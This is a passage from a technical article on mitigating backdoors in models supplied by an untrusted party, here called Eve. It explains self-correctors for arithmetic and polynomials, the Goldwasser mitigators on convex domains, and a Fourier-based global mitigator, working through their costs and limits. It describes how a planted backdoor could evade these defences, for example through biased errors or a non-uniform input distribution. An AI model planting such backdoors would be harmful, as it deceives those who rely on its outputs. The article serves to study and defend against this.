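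The identity is valid and the error rate is tiny, so the problem is in the queries. A single random number u can't spread a pair of numbers over all possible pairs. The last call always falls within a set of 10,000 pairs that Eve can work out from the sum she wants to corrupt, and each of those pairs is thousands of times as likely to be queried as it is to be a real input.

Multiplication shows how to avoid this. In the self-corrector that Warmbrand describes, the user splits both factors at random, x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, and adds up four products:

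xy = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂.

To multiply 595 by 1431 modulo 10,000, a user might split 595 into 4120 + 6475 and 1431 into 8002 + 3429. The program should return 8240, 7480, 2950 and 2775 for the four products. These add up to 21,445, so the answer is 1445, the last four digits of the true product, 851,445.

The user chooses x₁ and y₁ independently, so each of the four pairs is equally likely to be any pair. Eve therefore can't target 595 × 1431 without corrupting a large part of the multiplication table. If the program is wrong on at most 1/16 of pairs, a round fails with probability at most 1/4. Warmbrand's version uses 12 ln(1/β) rounds to reduce the failure rate to β. A failure rate of one in a million takes 166 rounds, or 664 calls.

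The user has to do the additions herself. This is reasonable when the program multiplies, because addition is easier. With the adding machine, however, she would be doing the machine's job by hand.

### Polynomials over a finite field

The same approach works for polynomials in many variables, a much richer class of functions. The simplest setting is a *finite field*, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero. The remainders on division by a prime number form such a field.

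Let f be a polynomial of degree d in n variables. To find f(x*), the defender draws a random direction b, which is a list of n field elements, and considers the line

ℓ(t) = x* + tb.

At t = 0 the line passes through x*. For any other fixed t, the point ℓ(t) is uniformly random, because multiplying a uniformly random b by a non-zero number and then adding x* leaves it uniformly random. Along the line, f is a polynomial in t of degree at most d, so its values at d + 1 points determine it. The defender queries the model at ℓ(1), ℓ(2), …, ℓ(d + 1), finds the polynomial that passes through the answers, and evaluates it at t = 0. The field must have at least d + 2 elements so that these d + 1 values of t are distinct and non-zero.

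Alam and Saalmann assume a model that is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs. By the union bound, a round then fails with probability at most 1/3. With 101 rounds, the majority vote is wrong at most about 0.03% of the time.

Noubir and Nussbaumer (1996), in *Self-correcting polynomial programs*, give the interpolation step as an explicit formula. For degree 2 it is

f(x*) = 3f(x* + b) − 3f(x* + 2b) + f(x* + 3b).

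As an example, take the field of remainders modulo 7 and the target f(x, y) = x² + xy + 3. There are 49 possible inputs. Eve cares about (2, 4), where the true value is 1, and her model returns 5 there. To interfere with the correction, she also makes the model return 0 at (3, 5), where the true value is 6. The defender runs three rounds:

| Direction b | Points queried | Model's outputs | Recovered value at (2, 4) |
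|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 5), (4, 6), (5, 0) | 0, 1, 0 | 4 |
| (3, 1) | (5, 5), (1, 6), (4, 0) | 4, 3, 5 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | (2, 6), (2, 1), (2, 3) | 5, 2, 6 | 1 |

The line in direction (1, 1) passes through the corrupted value at (3, 5) and gives 4 instead of 1, but the other two lines give 1, so the majority is correct. Four of the 49 possible directions give a wrong answer. Three of them reach (3, 5), and the fourth, (0, 0), stays at (2, 4). If the defender had queried Eve's model directly at (2, 4), she would have got the wrong answer every time.

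Self-correction needs less data than learning the function, and the difference grows quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 2 in 100 variables can have 5,151 coefficients, and learning it from scratch would take about that many labelled examples. A round of self-correction on a degree-2 polynomial takes three queries, however many variables it has.

The permitted error rate falls as the degree rises, from about 11% at degree 2 to 1.6% at degree 20. Noubir and Nussbaumer show that each round needs at least d + 1 queries, whichever points the defender picks. With a single variable, this is because, for any d points other than x*, the product of the factors (t − a), one for each point a, is a polynomial of degree d that is zero at all of those points but not at x*. The zero function gives the same d answers, so they can't determine the value at x*.

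In Noubir and Nussbaumer's algorithm, the defender makes one extra query on the line and discards the round if the result doesn't fit the polynomial through the other points. This check always catches a single wrong value, but several wrong values can agree with one another by chance. Noubir and Nussbaumer calculate that their algorithm tolerates more errors than a majority vote and needs fewer queries. However, they assume that errors are independent, as in the original calculator example, and Eve could choose errors that fit together.

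Gemmell, Lipton, Rubinfeld and colleagues (1991) extended random self-reducibility from polynomials over finite fields to polynomials over the rational numbers. But when real inputs occupy only a bounded region, a random shift can move a query outside that region, where the supplied model's measured accuracy may not hold.

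## Linear and polynomial functions of real inputs

Adding a random amount r to the attacked input x* can be a poor way to choose queries, because incomes, deductions and most other real quantities don't wrap around the way remainders in a finite group do.

Suppose an input consists of n real numbers and the possible inputs form a bounded *convex* set X, where convex means that X contains the straight segment between any two of its points. For example, X could be a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, with x* halfway between the centre and the surface. If the defender draws r uniformly from the ball, x* + r is uniform over a ball of the same size centred at x*. The two balls share only about 1.1% of their volume, so about 99% of queries at x* + r would fall outside X.

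Discarding those queries doesn't help, because the rest all fall in the region where the balls overlap, and Eve can work out that region from x*. Corrupting all of it would lower her model's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, and every remaining round would use a wrong value.

In their 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues solve this problem by choosing the query points on a straight line through x*.

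### Choosing points on a line

The simplest targets are *affine* functions, which multiply each input coordinate by a fixed number, add up the results and add a constant. Along any straight line, the graph of such a function is a straight line, so its values at two points x and x' on a line through x* determine its value at x*. The defender needs to choose these two points so that each, taken on its own, is uniform over X.

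The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw x uniformly from X.
2. Follow the ray from x* through x until it leaves X, and call the length of this segment t.
3. Draw a distance r' between 0 and t with probability density n·r^(n−1)/tⁿ, and let x' be the point on the ray at distance r' from x*.

By the *correlated sampling lemma* of Goldwasser and colleagues, x' is then distributed exactly uniformly over X, wherever x* is. A computer can carry out the third step by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and setting r' = t·u^(1/n).

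Drawing x' uniformly from the segment gives the wrong distribution. Suppose X is a disc and x* is its centre. Half of the points drawn this way would lie within half the radius, although that inner disc has only a quarter of the area. In n dimensions the inner ball has 2⁻ⁿ of the volume, which for n = 100 is less than one part in 10³⁰. Eve could corrupt the whole inner ball without measurable loss of accuracy, and half of the defender's queries at x' would land in it. Alam and Saalmann point out that equally spaced points, which work over a finite field, also have the wrong distribution here.

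The mistake is to treat the segment as equally wide everywhere. A random direction from x* corresponds to a very thin cone with its tip at x*. The cone's cross-section grows as r^(n−1) with distance r from the tip, so most of its volume is far from the tip. This is an instance of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, in which a condition with probability zero, such as "x' lies exactly on this line", does not determine a distribution until one specifies how to approach the condition as a limit.

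The proof of the lemma describes each point of X by its direction from x* and its distance r. In these coordinates, a small piece of volume is r^(n−1) dr times a factor that depends only on the direction. Because X is convex, the points of X in any given direction fill a single segment, from distance 0 to t. Given the direction of a uniformly random point, its distance therefore has density proportional to r^(n−1) on that segment. The point x' keeps the direction of x and gets a fresh distance from this density, so it has the same distribution as x.

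### The linear mitigator

Let r and r' be the distances of x and x' from x*. Along the line, the target has the form h(r) = αr + β, and the defender wants β, its value at distance 0. She queries the supplied model f at both points and computes

g = (1 − λ)·f(x) + λ·f(x'), where λ = r/(r − r').

Suppose h(r) = 2 + 5r and the points are at distances 0.9 and 0.6. A correct model returns 6.5 and 5. Then λ = 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the estimate is −2 × 6.5 + 3 × 5 = 2, which is correct. If the model instead returns 6.51 and 4.99, the estimate is 1.95. The errors of 0.01 grow to 0.05 because x* lies outside the interval between the two points, so the defender has to extrapolate.

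In high dimensions, the extrapolation distance is much larger relative to the gap between the points. For n = 100, half of all distances fall between 98.6% and 99.7% of t. With one point at each of these distances, the two weights in the formula are about −91 and 92, so errors of 0.01 in the values at the two points can produce an error of 1.8 in the result.

The mitigator limits this growth by discarding pairs that are too close together. It draws 320s pairs, where s is the security parameter, and drops every pair with |λ| > 4n. It then computes an estimate from each remaining pair and returns the median, which is accurate as long as more than half of the estimates are. A single bad estimate could ruin an average, because Eve's model can return arbitrarily large numbers on the inputs she corrupts.

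To reach a final error of at most δ, the theorem requires two things. The real labels must be within δ/(20n) of some affine rule on at least 99% of inputs, and the supplied model must be within δ/(20n) of the labels on at least 99%. The proof then goes as follows:

- At a typical point the model is within δ/(10n) of the rule. A pair that passes the filter multiplies errors by at most 9n, so its estimate is within 0.9δ of the right answer.
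- The chance that the labels or the model are too far off at x or x' is at most 4%, by the union bound.
- At least one pair in eight passes the filter. Even if all the bad pairs are among these, at most 8 × 4% = 32% of the estimates are bad, so the median is very likely to be good.

For large n, about 78% of pairs pass, so the mitigator can probably tolerate more errors than the theorem allows. The chance of a final error above 0.9δ is at most 4e⁻ˢ. With s = 20, this chance is less than one in 100 million, and each answer takes at most 12,800 queries.

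The mitigator makes O(s) queries, whatever the dimension, and uses trusted samples only to check the model's loss. Its running time is proportional to sn. No method with this many queries can improve on that, because writing down the query points alone takes that long.

The requirement on precision is much harder to meet. Suppose a tax return contains 100 numbers and the IRS wants to know each taxpayer's underpayment to within $100. Eve's model then has to be within five cents of the true underpayment on 99% of returns. The true underpayments must also be within five cents of an affine function on 99% of returns, which seems implausible for tax evasion.

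### Cancelling Eve's bias

Eve can still push the answer in either direction within the permitted error. Suppose x* is the centre of a 100-dimensional unit ball, and at every input Eve's model returns the correct answer plus 1 − r dollars, where r is the distance from x*. About 99% of inputs are more than 0.955 from x*, so the model is off by less than five cents on those. But the added error is a linear function of r, so every pair extrapolates to an answer exactly $1 too high, and the median of these estimates is also $1 too high.

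The improved mitigator of Goldwasser and colleagues uses trusted samples to cancel this bias. It assumes that each label is the affine rule's output plus *benign noise*, a random error that doesn't depend on the input, is symmetric about zero and rarely exceeds δ/n. This assumption restricts only the true labels, so an adversary can corrupt the supplied model as much as before.

For each trusted sample, an input x with its label y, the defender draws a point x' as before and computes

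g = (1 − λ)·y + λ·f(x').

The true label replaces the model's output at x, so Eve can influence g only through x'. Her contribution is λ·(f(x') − y'), where y' is the label that x' would have. The defender doesn't know y', but she does know the label of x, and the two points play interchangeable roles. She can therefore compute

b = λ'·(f(x) − y), where λ' = r'/(r' − r),

which has the same distribution as Eve's contribution. Subtracting b from g gives a value whose distribution is symmetric about the right answer.

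The two quantities have to come from separate, independent trusted samples so that their difference is distributed symmetrically about zero. If two random variables depend on each other, their difference can be asymmetric even when they have the same distribution. For example, suppose (X, Y) is equally likely to be (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, −1). Both X and Y take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, but X − Y is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 one third of the time.

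The defender now has many values spread symmetrically around the right answer, though some may be very far from it. She combines them with a *mean of medians*. She splits the k values into about √k batches of √k values each, takes the median of each batch and averages the medians.

To see why this works, suppose the right answer is 0 and there are 10,000 values. Two thirds of them are plus or minus 1 and the rest are plus or minus a million, with either sign equally likely. The plain average will typically be off by thousands. The median of all the values will almost certainly be close to +1 or −1. The best-known robust estimator, the *median of means*, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. With batches of 100, nearly every batch contains some of the huge values, so this estimate will typically be off by thousands too. But the median of each batch will almost certainly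 lie between −1 and +1, and the average of 100 such medians will typically be within about 0.1 of zero.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the mean of medians is accurate if the whole distribution is symmetric and at least two thirds of the values lie within a fixed distance of the centre. The other values can be arbitrarily extreme. More advanced estimators converge faster, but the researchers prefer this one because simplicity is an advantage in a security mechanism.

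By symmetry, the resulting mitigator is unbiased in any dimension, so Eve can no longer shift the average answer for her clients.

The theorem also promises a smaller loss of precision. With s trusted samples and 2s queries, an error of δ/n in the supplied model grows to at most

(1/n + ln(s)/s^(1/4))·δ,

except with a probability that is negligible in s. Setting s = √n·ln(n) brings this below δ/n^(1/10) once n is large enough. For n = 10,000, that choice would mean about 920 trusted samples, compared with the 10,000 or so needed to learn the rule from scratch.

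However, "large enough" here means n greater than about 10⁵¹. With a million input coordinates, the proven error is 0.88δ, whereas δ/n^(1/10) would be 0.25δ. The bound on the probability of failure, 4·exp(−(ln s)²/1152), is also above 1, and so guarantees nothing, until s exceeds about 2 × 10¹⁷. The constants in the proof are probably loose and the method may do much better, but for any realistic number of samples the theorem proves only that the answers are unbiased.

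### Polynomials

For a polynomial of degree d in n variables, the defender queries d + 1 points on a line through x*, as she would over a finite field. She draws the first point uniformly from X, then resamples its distance from x* d times to get the others. Each point is individually uniform over X, and the points are independent given the line.

Let r₀, …, r_d be the distances of these points from x*, as fractions of the segment's length t. If the polynomial along the line is a₀ + a₁r + … + a_d·r^d, its values at the points are R·a, where a is the list of coefficients and R is a *Vandermonde matrix*, in which the row for a point at distance r is 1, r, r², …, r^d. The defender queries the model at every point, multiplies the list of answers by the inverse of R and keeps the first coefficient, a₀, as her estimate of the value at x*. She repeats this for s random lines and returns the median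 estimate.

Inverting the matrix can greatly magnify the model's errors, especially when two of the points are close together. Goldwasser and colleagues bound this magnification using an argument similar to the birthday problem. They divide the segment into 20d² intervals that are equally likely to contain a given point. With probability at least 5/6, no two of the d + 1 points fall in the same interval or in neighbouring ones, and every interval is at least 1/(40nd²) wide. In that case, a classical bound on Vandermonde matrices implies that the inverse multiplies errors by at most (80nd²)^d.

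For a final error of δ₁, the supplied model therefore has to be within

δ₀ = δ₁/(4·(80nd²)^d)

of the true labels on all but a fraction ε of inputs, where ε is at most 1/(20d). The labels must be equally close to a polynomial of degree d. (The formal theorem prints δ₀ as a product, δ₁/4 times (80nd²)^d, which would let the supplied model be far less precise than the output. The algorithm and the proof both need the quotient.) Under these conditions, each line gives a good estimate with probability at least 19/30, and the chance that the median is bad falls exponentially as s grows.

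The method uses s(d + 1) queries and no trusted samples, but the supplied model has to be far more precise than the output. With n = 100, it has to be about 4 billion times more precise for d = 2 and about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ times for d = 3. If the IRS wanted answers to within $100, then even with d = 2, Eve's model would have to be accurate to within a few millionths of a cent on at least 97.5% of returns. Many models compute with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, too few to express answers that precisely.

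These factors allow for unlucky lines, and errors grow less on a typical line. With n = 100 and three points at the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the distances, errors grow by a factor of about 71,000. A careful analysis might therefore show that a much less precise model is good enough, but probably not one only as precise as an ordinary regression model.

### A loss that no method can avoid

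Goldwasser and colleagues also show that some loss of this kind is unavoidable if the defender wants the true polynomial's value at x* and has no trusted samples. Their argument compares two possible target functions on the unit ball, for an even degree d:

h₀(x) = 0 and h₁(x) = (1 − |x|²)^(d/2),

where |x| is the distance from the centre. At the centre, h₀ is 0 and h₁ is 1. But in high dimensions nearly all of the ball's volume is close to its surface, where h₁ is almost zero. The chance that h₁ exceeds n^(−d/4) at a random input is at most e^(−√n/2).

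Suppose Eve supplies a model that always returns 0. It is very accurate whether the target is h₀ or h₁, and querying it can't help the defender tell which is correct. The defender's answer at the centre will have the same distribution in both cases, so it can't reliably be less than 0.5 away from both 0 and 1. Precision must therefore fall by a factor of at least n^(d/4)/2. The researchers add that a slightly more elaborate argument gives a similar result even if the defender has trusted samples.

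For n = 100 and d = 2, this lower bound is 5, far below 4 billion. The gap is partly due to the shape of the set. Suppose instead that X is a cone of height 1 with x* at its tip, and let z be the distance from the tip along the axis. The function (1 − z)^d is 1 at the tip, but it is below (4.6/n)^d on 99% of the cone. By the same reasoning, the loss on a cone must be at least of order n^d. For affine rules, where d = 1, this matches the basic mitigator's loss up to a constant factor.

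This does not rule out a better mitigator in the wider sense, where the output only has to match a canonical model. In the example, the zero function is accurate on average for both populations, so the defender could choose it as the canonical model for both. Her answer at the centre would then be wrong if the target were h₁, but Eve would not have influenced it.

### Testing whether a function is a polynomial

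*Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2022) addresses a similar obstacle in a different problem. It gives a test for whether a function of n real numbers is a polynomial of degree d or differs from every such polynomial on a noticeable fraction of inputs drawn from an unknown distribution. Like the linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, this test includes a self-corrector.

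No uniform distribution exists over all of n-dimensional space, so the algorithm draws its query points from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Shifting a Gaussian by a short distance barely changes it, so when the input is close to the centre, a random shift works almost as well as it does in a finite group. For an input farther away, the algorithm computes corrected values at points near the centre and extrapolates from them. For a linear function, it would scale an input at distance 2 down by a factor of 100, compute the corrected value there, and multiply the result by 100.

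The test for approximate polynomials guarantees acceptance only for functions that are close to a polynomial at every point in space. Goldwasser and colleagues object that this condition assumes away any backdoor, and that a defender can't check it efficiently, though she can efficiently check average accuracy.

The loss of precision is also far greater. Arora and colleagues bound it by 2^((2n)^O(d))·R^d, where R is the radius of a ball that contains most inputs. With the constants in their proof, the first factor has more than 10²⁰⁶ digits when n = 100 and d = 2. Nearly all of this loss comes from proving that the corrected function is close to a polynomial. The loss from computing a corrected value depends on d and R but not on n. For linear functions, they prove a much better overall bound, of order R·n^1.5.

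In return, their test works for inputs from an unknown distribution, whereas the mitigators above need a known one. This is possible because the test also requires the function to behave well on the Gaussian queries. Those may look nothing like real inputs, so an honestly trained model that saw only real data could easily fail the test. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) later reduced the number of queries from order d⁵ + (d²/ε)·log(1/ε) to order d⁵ + d²/ε, where ε is the fraction of inputs on which a function must differ from every polynomial for the test to reject it. The paper doesn't address the loss of precision.

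### The cost of assuming uniform inputs

All three mitigators require real inputs to be uniformly distributed over a convex set. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some assumption about the input distribution is necessary in general, but this one is strong, and even slight departures from it can be dangerous in high dimensions.

Suppose each input has 1,000 independent coordinates between 0 and 1. Real inputs are 10% more common in the lower half of each coordinate's range than under a uniform distribution, and 10% less common in the upper half. Eve corrupts every input that has at least 487 coordinates in the upper half. About 1% of real inputs meet this condition, compared with about 80% of uniformly random queries. Her model therefore still looks about 99% accurate on real inputs, but most of the mitigator's estimates would come from values Eve chose, so the median would not protect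 the defender.

If the defender knew the true distribution, she could adapt the sampling step by drawing x from the population and choosing the distance of x' with a density proportional to r^(n−1) times the population's density at that point on the line. Each query would then have the right distribution. But estimating a density in hundreds of dimensions is usually harder than fitting a linear rule, so a defender who could do it would have little need for Eve's help.

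Convexity is also a problem because tax returns include categories such as filing status. A point on the line between a married couple's return and a single person's would have a status between married and single, which does not exist. Even when every entry is a number, a mixture of two real returns may be one that nobody would file. The IRS could ask Eve for a model that is also accurate on such returns, but it could not check that accuracy, because there is no taxpayer to audit and so no true label.

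The assumption is more realistic when the buyer controls the inputs. An engineer might order a fast approximation to a slow computer simulation whose settings can take any values within fixed ranges. She can draw settings uniformly from those ranges and run the simulation on a few hundred of them to get trusted samples. The accuracy she measures then applies to the same distribution that the mitigator queries. The simulation's output would still have to be extremely close to a low-degree polynomial.

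## Functions with a few large Fourier coefficients

The linear and polynomial mitigators are local. When inputs are bit strings, the defender can sometimes mitigate globally, which produces a complete clean model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for a class of target functions they define through Fourier analysis.

### Writing a rule as a sum of parities

Each input x consists of n bits, written as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. Yes-or-no labels are also +1 or −1. The *parity* of a set S of bits, written χ_S(x), is the product of the bits in S. It is −1 if an odd number of them are −1, and +1 otherwise. The parity of the empty set is always 1.

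Every function on n bits equals exactly one weighted sum of parities. This sum is its *Fourier expansion*, and the weights are its *Fourier coefficients*. One of the examples in the textbook by O'Donnell (2021) is the majority of three bits:

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

For the input (+1, +1, −1), the right-hand side is ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, which is correct.

The coefficient of f on the set S is the average of f(x)·χ_S(x) over all inputs. If a yes-or-no function f has coefficient c on S, then f and the parity χ_S agree on a fraction (1 + c)/2 of inputs. For the majority of three bits, the first bit matches the majority on six of the eight possible inputs, so its coefficient is ½. The product of all three bits matches the majority on only two of the eight, so its coefficient is −½.

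By Parseval's theorem, the squares of the coefficients add up to the average of f(x)², which is 1 for any yes-or-no function. So at most 1/τ² coefficients can have size τ or more, however many bits there are. For example, at most four can have size ½ or more, and at most 10,000 can have size 0.01 or more. The majority function reaches the first of these limits, with four coefficients whose squares are ¼ each.

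### Heavy functions

For a threshold τ, a function is *τ-heavy* if every nonzero Fourier coefficient is at least τ in absolute value. The majority of three bits is ½-heavy, and it remains so if the input also contains 17 bits that don't affect the output.

A *k-junta* is a yes-or-no function that depends on only k of the n bits. A decision tree of depth d reads at most d bits, one at a time, before it outputs a label. The *degree* of a function is the number of bits in the largest parity in its expansion, which is at most k for a k-junta and at most d for a tree of depth d. The coefficients of a yes-or-no function of degree d are all multiples of 2^(1−d), so the function is 2^(1−d)-heavy. A rule that uses ten bits is therefore at least 1/512-heavy.

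Heavy functions can also have high degree. The parity of 50 bits has degree 50 but only one non-zero coefficient, which is 1. Some simple rules, however, are far from heavy. The majority of 101 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ non-zero coefficients, so by Parseval's theorem the smallest is at most 2⁻⁵⁰ in absolute value. A fraud score that adds up many weak warning signs is probably more like this majority rule than like a small junta.

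### Searching for the large coefficients

A defender with trusted samples can estimate the Fourier coefficient on any given set of bits by averaging the label times the parity of those bits. But there are 2ⁿ sets, and she doesn't know which ones have large coefficients. The *Goldreich–Levin algorithm*, from a 1989 proof about one-way functions, finds them by querying the function. *Lecture 18* (Rubinfeld and Peng, 2026) describes a version that Kushilevitz and Mansour developed for learning in 1991.

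The search goes through the bits in order, splitting each remaining branch into the sets that contain the current bit and the sets that don't. The algorithm estimates the *weight* of each branch, which is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the sets in it. If the defender is looking for coefficients of size θ or more, any branch that contains one has weight at least θ². The algorithm drops a branch if its estimated weight is below ¾θ², and otherwise continues to the next bit. By Parseval's theorem, the weights at any level add up to 1, so the algorithm keeps at most about 1/θ² branches per level. The search visits on the order of n/θ² branches in total.

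To estimate a weight, the algorithm doesn't need the individual coefficients. Suppose it has dealt with the first k bits, and the branch contains the sets that include exactly the bits T among them. The algorithm draws the other n − k bits at random and calls them x. It then draws two independent random versions of the first k bits, y₁ and y₂, and computes

f(y₁x)·χ_T(y₁)·f(y₂x)·χ_T(y₂).

The average of this product over many draws converges to the weight of the branch. Multiplying by χ_T and averaging over the first k bits cancels the contribution of every set outside the branch.

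Each query on its own is a uniformly random input, but the two queries in a pair share their last n − k bits. Trusted samples almost never come in such pairs. For example, two random 100-bit inputs have the same last 50 bits with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. Rubinfeld and Peng note that nobody knows how to find the large coefficients efficiently from random samples alone.

Suppose the target is the majority of bits 3, 8 and 15 in a 20-bit input. The search follows one branch until bit 3, where it splits into two of weight ½. At bit 8, each of these splits into two of weight ¼. The four resulting branches lead to the sets {3}, {8}, {15} and {3, 8, 15}. If the estimates are accurate, the search estimates the weights of only 122 branches, although there are 1,048,576 sets of input bits.

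With 20 bits, it would be better for the defender to query all of the roughly one million inputs and compute every coefficient directly. But for the same rule on 300 bits, where querying every input is impossible, the search would check fewer than 2,400 branches. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) gives a version that runs in time proportional to n·log n for a fixed threshold and failure probability.

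### Keeping the list and discarding the values

The global mitigator of Goldwasser and colleagues has three steps:

1. Run the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the supplied model, so that the resulting list contains every set whose coefficient is at least 2τ/3 in size and no set whose coefficient is below τ/2.
2. For each set S on the list, estimate the coefficient again as the average of y·χ_S(x) over trusted samples (x, y).
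3. Output the sum of the listed parities, weighted by the new estimates. If labels are yes or no, output the sign of this sum.

The mitigator uses only the list of sets from Eve's model, not the sizes of her coefficients, which she could have shifted slightly.

For yes-or-no labels, the theorem allows an error rate of (τ/12)². In the 20-bit example, where τ = ½, this is 1/576, so Eve can corrupt about 1,820 of the 1,048,576 inputs. Each coefficient is an average over all inputs, and changing one output from +1 to −1 moves it by 2/1,048,576. Eve's changes can shift any coefficient by at most about 0.0035 in total. The four large coefficients stay between 0.496 and 0.504 in size, and the others stay below 0.004. The mitigator lists everything above ⅓ and nothing below ¼, so it gets the same four sets wherever Eve places her errors.

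The defender then estimates four numbers. The sign in the third step is correct on every input if each estimate is within ¼ of the true value. If the labels follow the majority rule exactly, about 510 trusted samples are enough for this, with a failure probability of at most one in a million. The output then equals the majority function on every input, including those Eve corrupted.

In an example this small, however, the IRS would gain nothing by using Eve's model. There are only 291,840 ways to choose three bits and a rule on them, so a computer could test them all against the trusted data. About 200 samples would be enough to eliminate every wrong rule with the same reliability, whereas just checking that the model's error rate is below 1/576 takes about 1,700, even if the model makes no mistakes on them.

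### Why Eve cannot change the list

In the proof for the general case, loss is the average squared difference from the labels. Suppose Eve's model f and some τ-heavy function h each have a population loss of at most ε₀. If distance is the square root of the average squared difference, both functions are within √ε₀ of the labels, so by the triangle inequality they are within 2√ε₀ of each other.

Parseval's theorem, applied to f − h, implies that the squared differences between the coefficients of f and h add up to at most 4ε₀, so no single coefficient can differ by more than 2√ε₀. The assumption ε₀ ≤ (τ/6)² limits this difference to τ/3.

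If h has a non-zero coefficient on a set, that coefficient has size at least τ, so f's coefficient on the same set has size at least 2τ/3. If h's coefficient is zero, f's has size at most τ/3. The algorithm's lower cut-off, τ/2, lies between these two bounds on f's coefficients, so except with negligible probability the list consists of exactly the sets on which h has a non-zero coefficient.

The mitigator uses only the list and the trusted samples to compute its output. The list is almost always the same, and Eve doesn't influence the samples, so the distribution of the output hardly depends on her choice of f. This gives security in total variation distance. The canonical distribution is the distribution of the mitigator's output if it received h instead of Eve's model.

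The new model is accurate because it uses all the parities in h, with weights estimated from the labels. With enough trusted samples, its squared loss exceeds that of h by as little as the defender likes. For yes-or-no labels, converting between squared loss and error rate introduces a factor of four, so the theorem guarantees an error rate at most slightly above 4ε₀.

The gap around the cut-off makes the method secure. If the target had a coefficient close to τ/2, Eve could push it to either side and so choose which of two models the IRS ended up with. Ordinary learning doesn't need the gap, because including or leaving out one small coefficient barely affects average accuracy. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, describes how queries allow efficient learning of every decision tree with few leaves, however deep. But a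 deep tree can have tiny coefficients, and the security proof here doesn't cover it.

### How much error the method can tolerate

Goldwasser and colleagues show that their technique can't tolerate a squared loss of τ². Suppose the true label is ½x₁ + ½x₂, so τ = ½. Eve could supply either ½x₁ or ½x₂. Each differs from the label by ½ on every input, so its squared loss is ¼, which is τ².

A secure mitigator has to produce practically the same output for both models. But the Goldreich–Levin algorithm would list only the first bit for one model and only the second for the other, because each model completely lacks the other coefficient. The researchers conclude that going beyond τ², if it is possible at all, would require new ideas.

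This example requires labels that can take values between −1 and +1. A yes-or-no model can't omit a term, because its outputs would no longer all be +1 or −1. To remove a coefficient of size τ from such a model, Eve has to change its output on at least a fraction τ/2 of inputs. For the majority of three bits, that fraction is a quarter.

For yes-or-no labels, the theorem's accuracy requirement is therefore stricter than necessary. If Eve's model and the heavy rule each disagree with the labels on at most a fraction ε₀ of inputs, they disagree with each other on at most 2ε₀, so each coefficient differs by at most 4ε₀. The argument about the gap works if this difference is at most τ/3, so ε₀ can be as large as τ/12 rather than (τ/12)². When τ = ½, τ/12 is one input in 24. The output's guaranteed error rate would still be about 4ε₀, so the guarantee would be weaker if Eve's model were less accurate.

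### Compared with learning from scratch

Goldwasser and colleagues compare mitigation with learning for yes-or-no functions of degree at most log₂ n, which include juntas on at most log₂ n variables and decision trees of depth at most log₂ n. Such functions are 2/n-heavy, so the mitigator runs in polynomial time.

A learner with only random samples can use the *low-degree algorithm*, which estimates the coefficient on every set of up to log₂ n bits. With 1,024 bits, there are about 3 × 10²³ sets of at most ten bits. The running time is n^O(log n), which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

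Faster methods exist for juntas, but they don't close the gap. According to Servedio, the best known algorithm for learning a k-junta from uniformly random samples takes about n^(0.6k) time, or 10¹⁸ steps for ten relevant bits out of 1,024. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) cites strong evidence that the exponent must grow in proportion to k. If so, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn juntas with k = log₂ n, which Goldwasser and colleagues also conjecture.

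Queries make juntas much easier to learn because the learner can find a relevant bit by binary search. The learner finds two inputs with different labels and builds a third by taking half of the differing bits from each. The third input's label must differ from that of one of the original two, and those two inputs differ in half as many bits. After at most ten such steps on 1,024-bit inputs, the remaining pair differs in a single bit, which must be relevant.

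The mitigator's running time, however, is a polynomial of high degree. In Rubinfeld and Peng's version, the search visits about n/θ² branches, and estimating each weight accurately enough takes about 1/θ⁴ queries. When θ is of order 1/n, the total number of queries grows roughly as n⁷. For 1,024 bits this is about 10²¹, more than the 10¹⁸ steps of the best junta learner. Ignoring constants, the mitigator would become faster than that learner only at a few thousand bits, where both would be far too slow to use.

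Parities show a more practical advantage. If every label is correct, a learner can identify an unknown parity from slightly more than n random samples. Each sample gives one linear equation about which bits belong to the set, and Gaussian elimination solves the system. But elimination combines the equations, so a few wrong labels can ruin the answer. Finding the set despite such errors is called *learning parity with noise*, and cryptographers widely believe it is infeasible for large n. For any constant noise rate below one half, the fastest algorithm Servedio lists takes time 2^O(n/log n).

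For a parity, τ = 1, and the theorem allows one label in 144 to be wrong. A learner could pick n samples, solve the equations as if all their labels were correct, and check the answer on further samples. This would take about 1,000 attempts with 1,000 bits, which is easy, but about 10³⁰ attempts with 10,000 bits.

A defender with Eve's model can run the Goldreich–Levin algorithm instead. Only one branch survives at each level, so for 10,000 bits the search tests 20,000 branches. This takes around 140 million queries, which is feasible for a fast model. She also needs several hundred trusted samples to check the model's error rate, and a few dozen to confirm the sign of the single coefficient. These sample counts don't grow with n, whereas learning the parity from scratch takes at least about n samples. Eve's model is useful even though it may be wrong as often as the labels are, because the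 defender can choose where to query it.

### The price

For a target with small coefficients, the theorem requires an extremely accurate model. With n = 100 and τ = 2/n = 0.02, Eve's error rate must be below (0.02/12)², or about 3 in a million. To confirm this, the IRS would need more than a million trusted samples on which her model made no mistakes. Under the weaker condition for yes-or-no labels, the error rate only has to be below τ/12, or one in 600, which the IRS could confirm with about 1,800 samples.

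Re-estimating the coefficients also takes many trusted samples. The theorem's sample size grows as 1/τ² divided by the extra loss the defender will accept. For τ = 0.02 and an output that is wrong on at most 10% of inputs, the constants in the proof give about 6 million samples. Reducing the error to about 2 in 100,000 inputs would take more than 50 billion.

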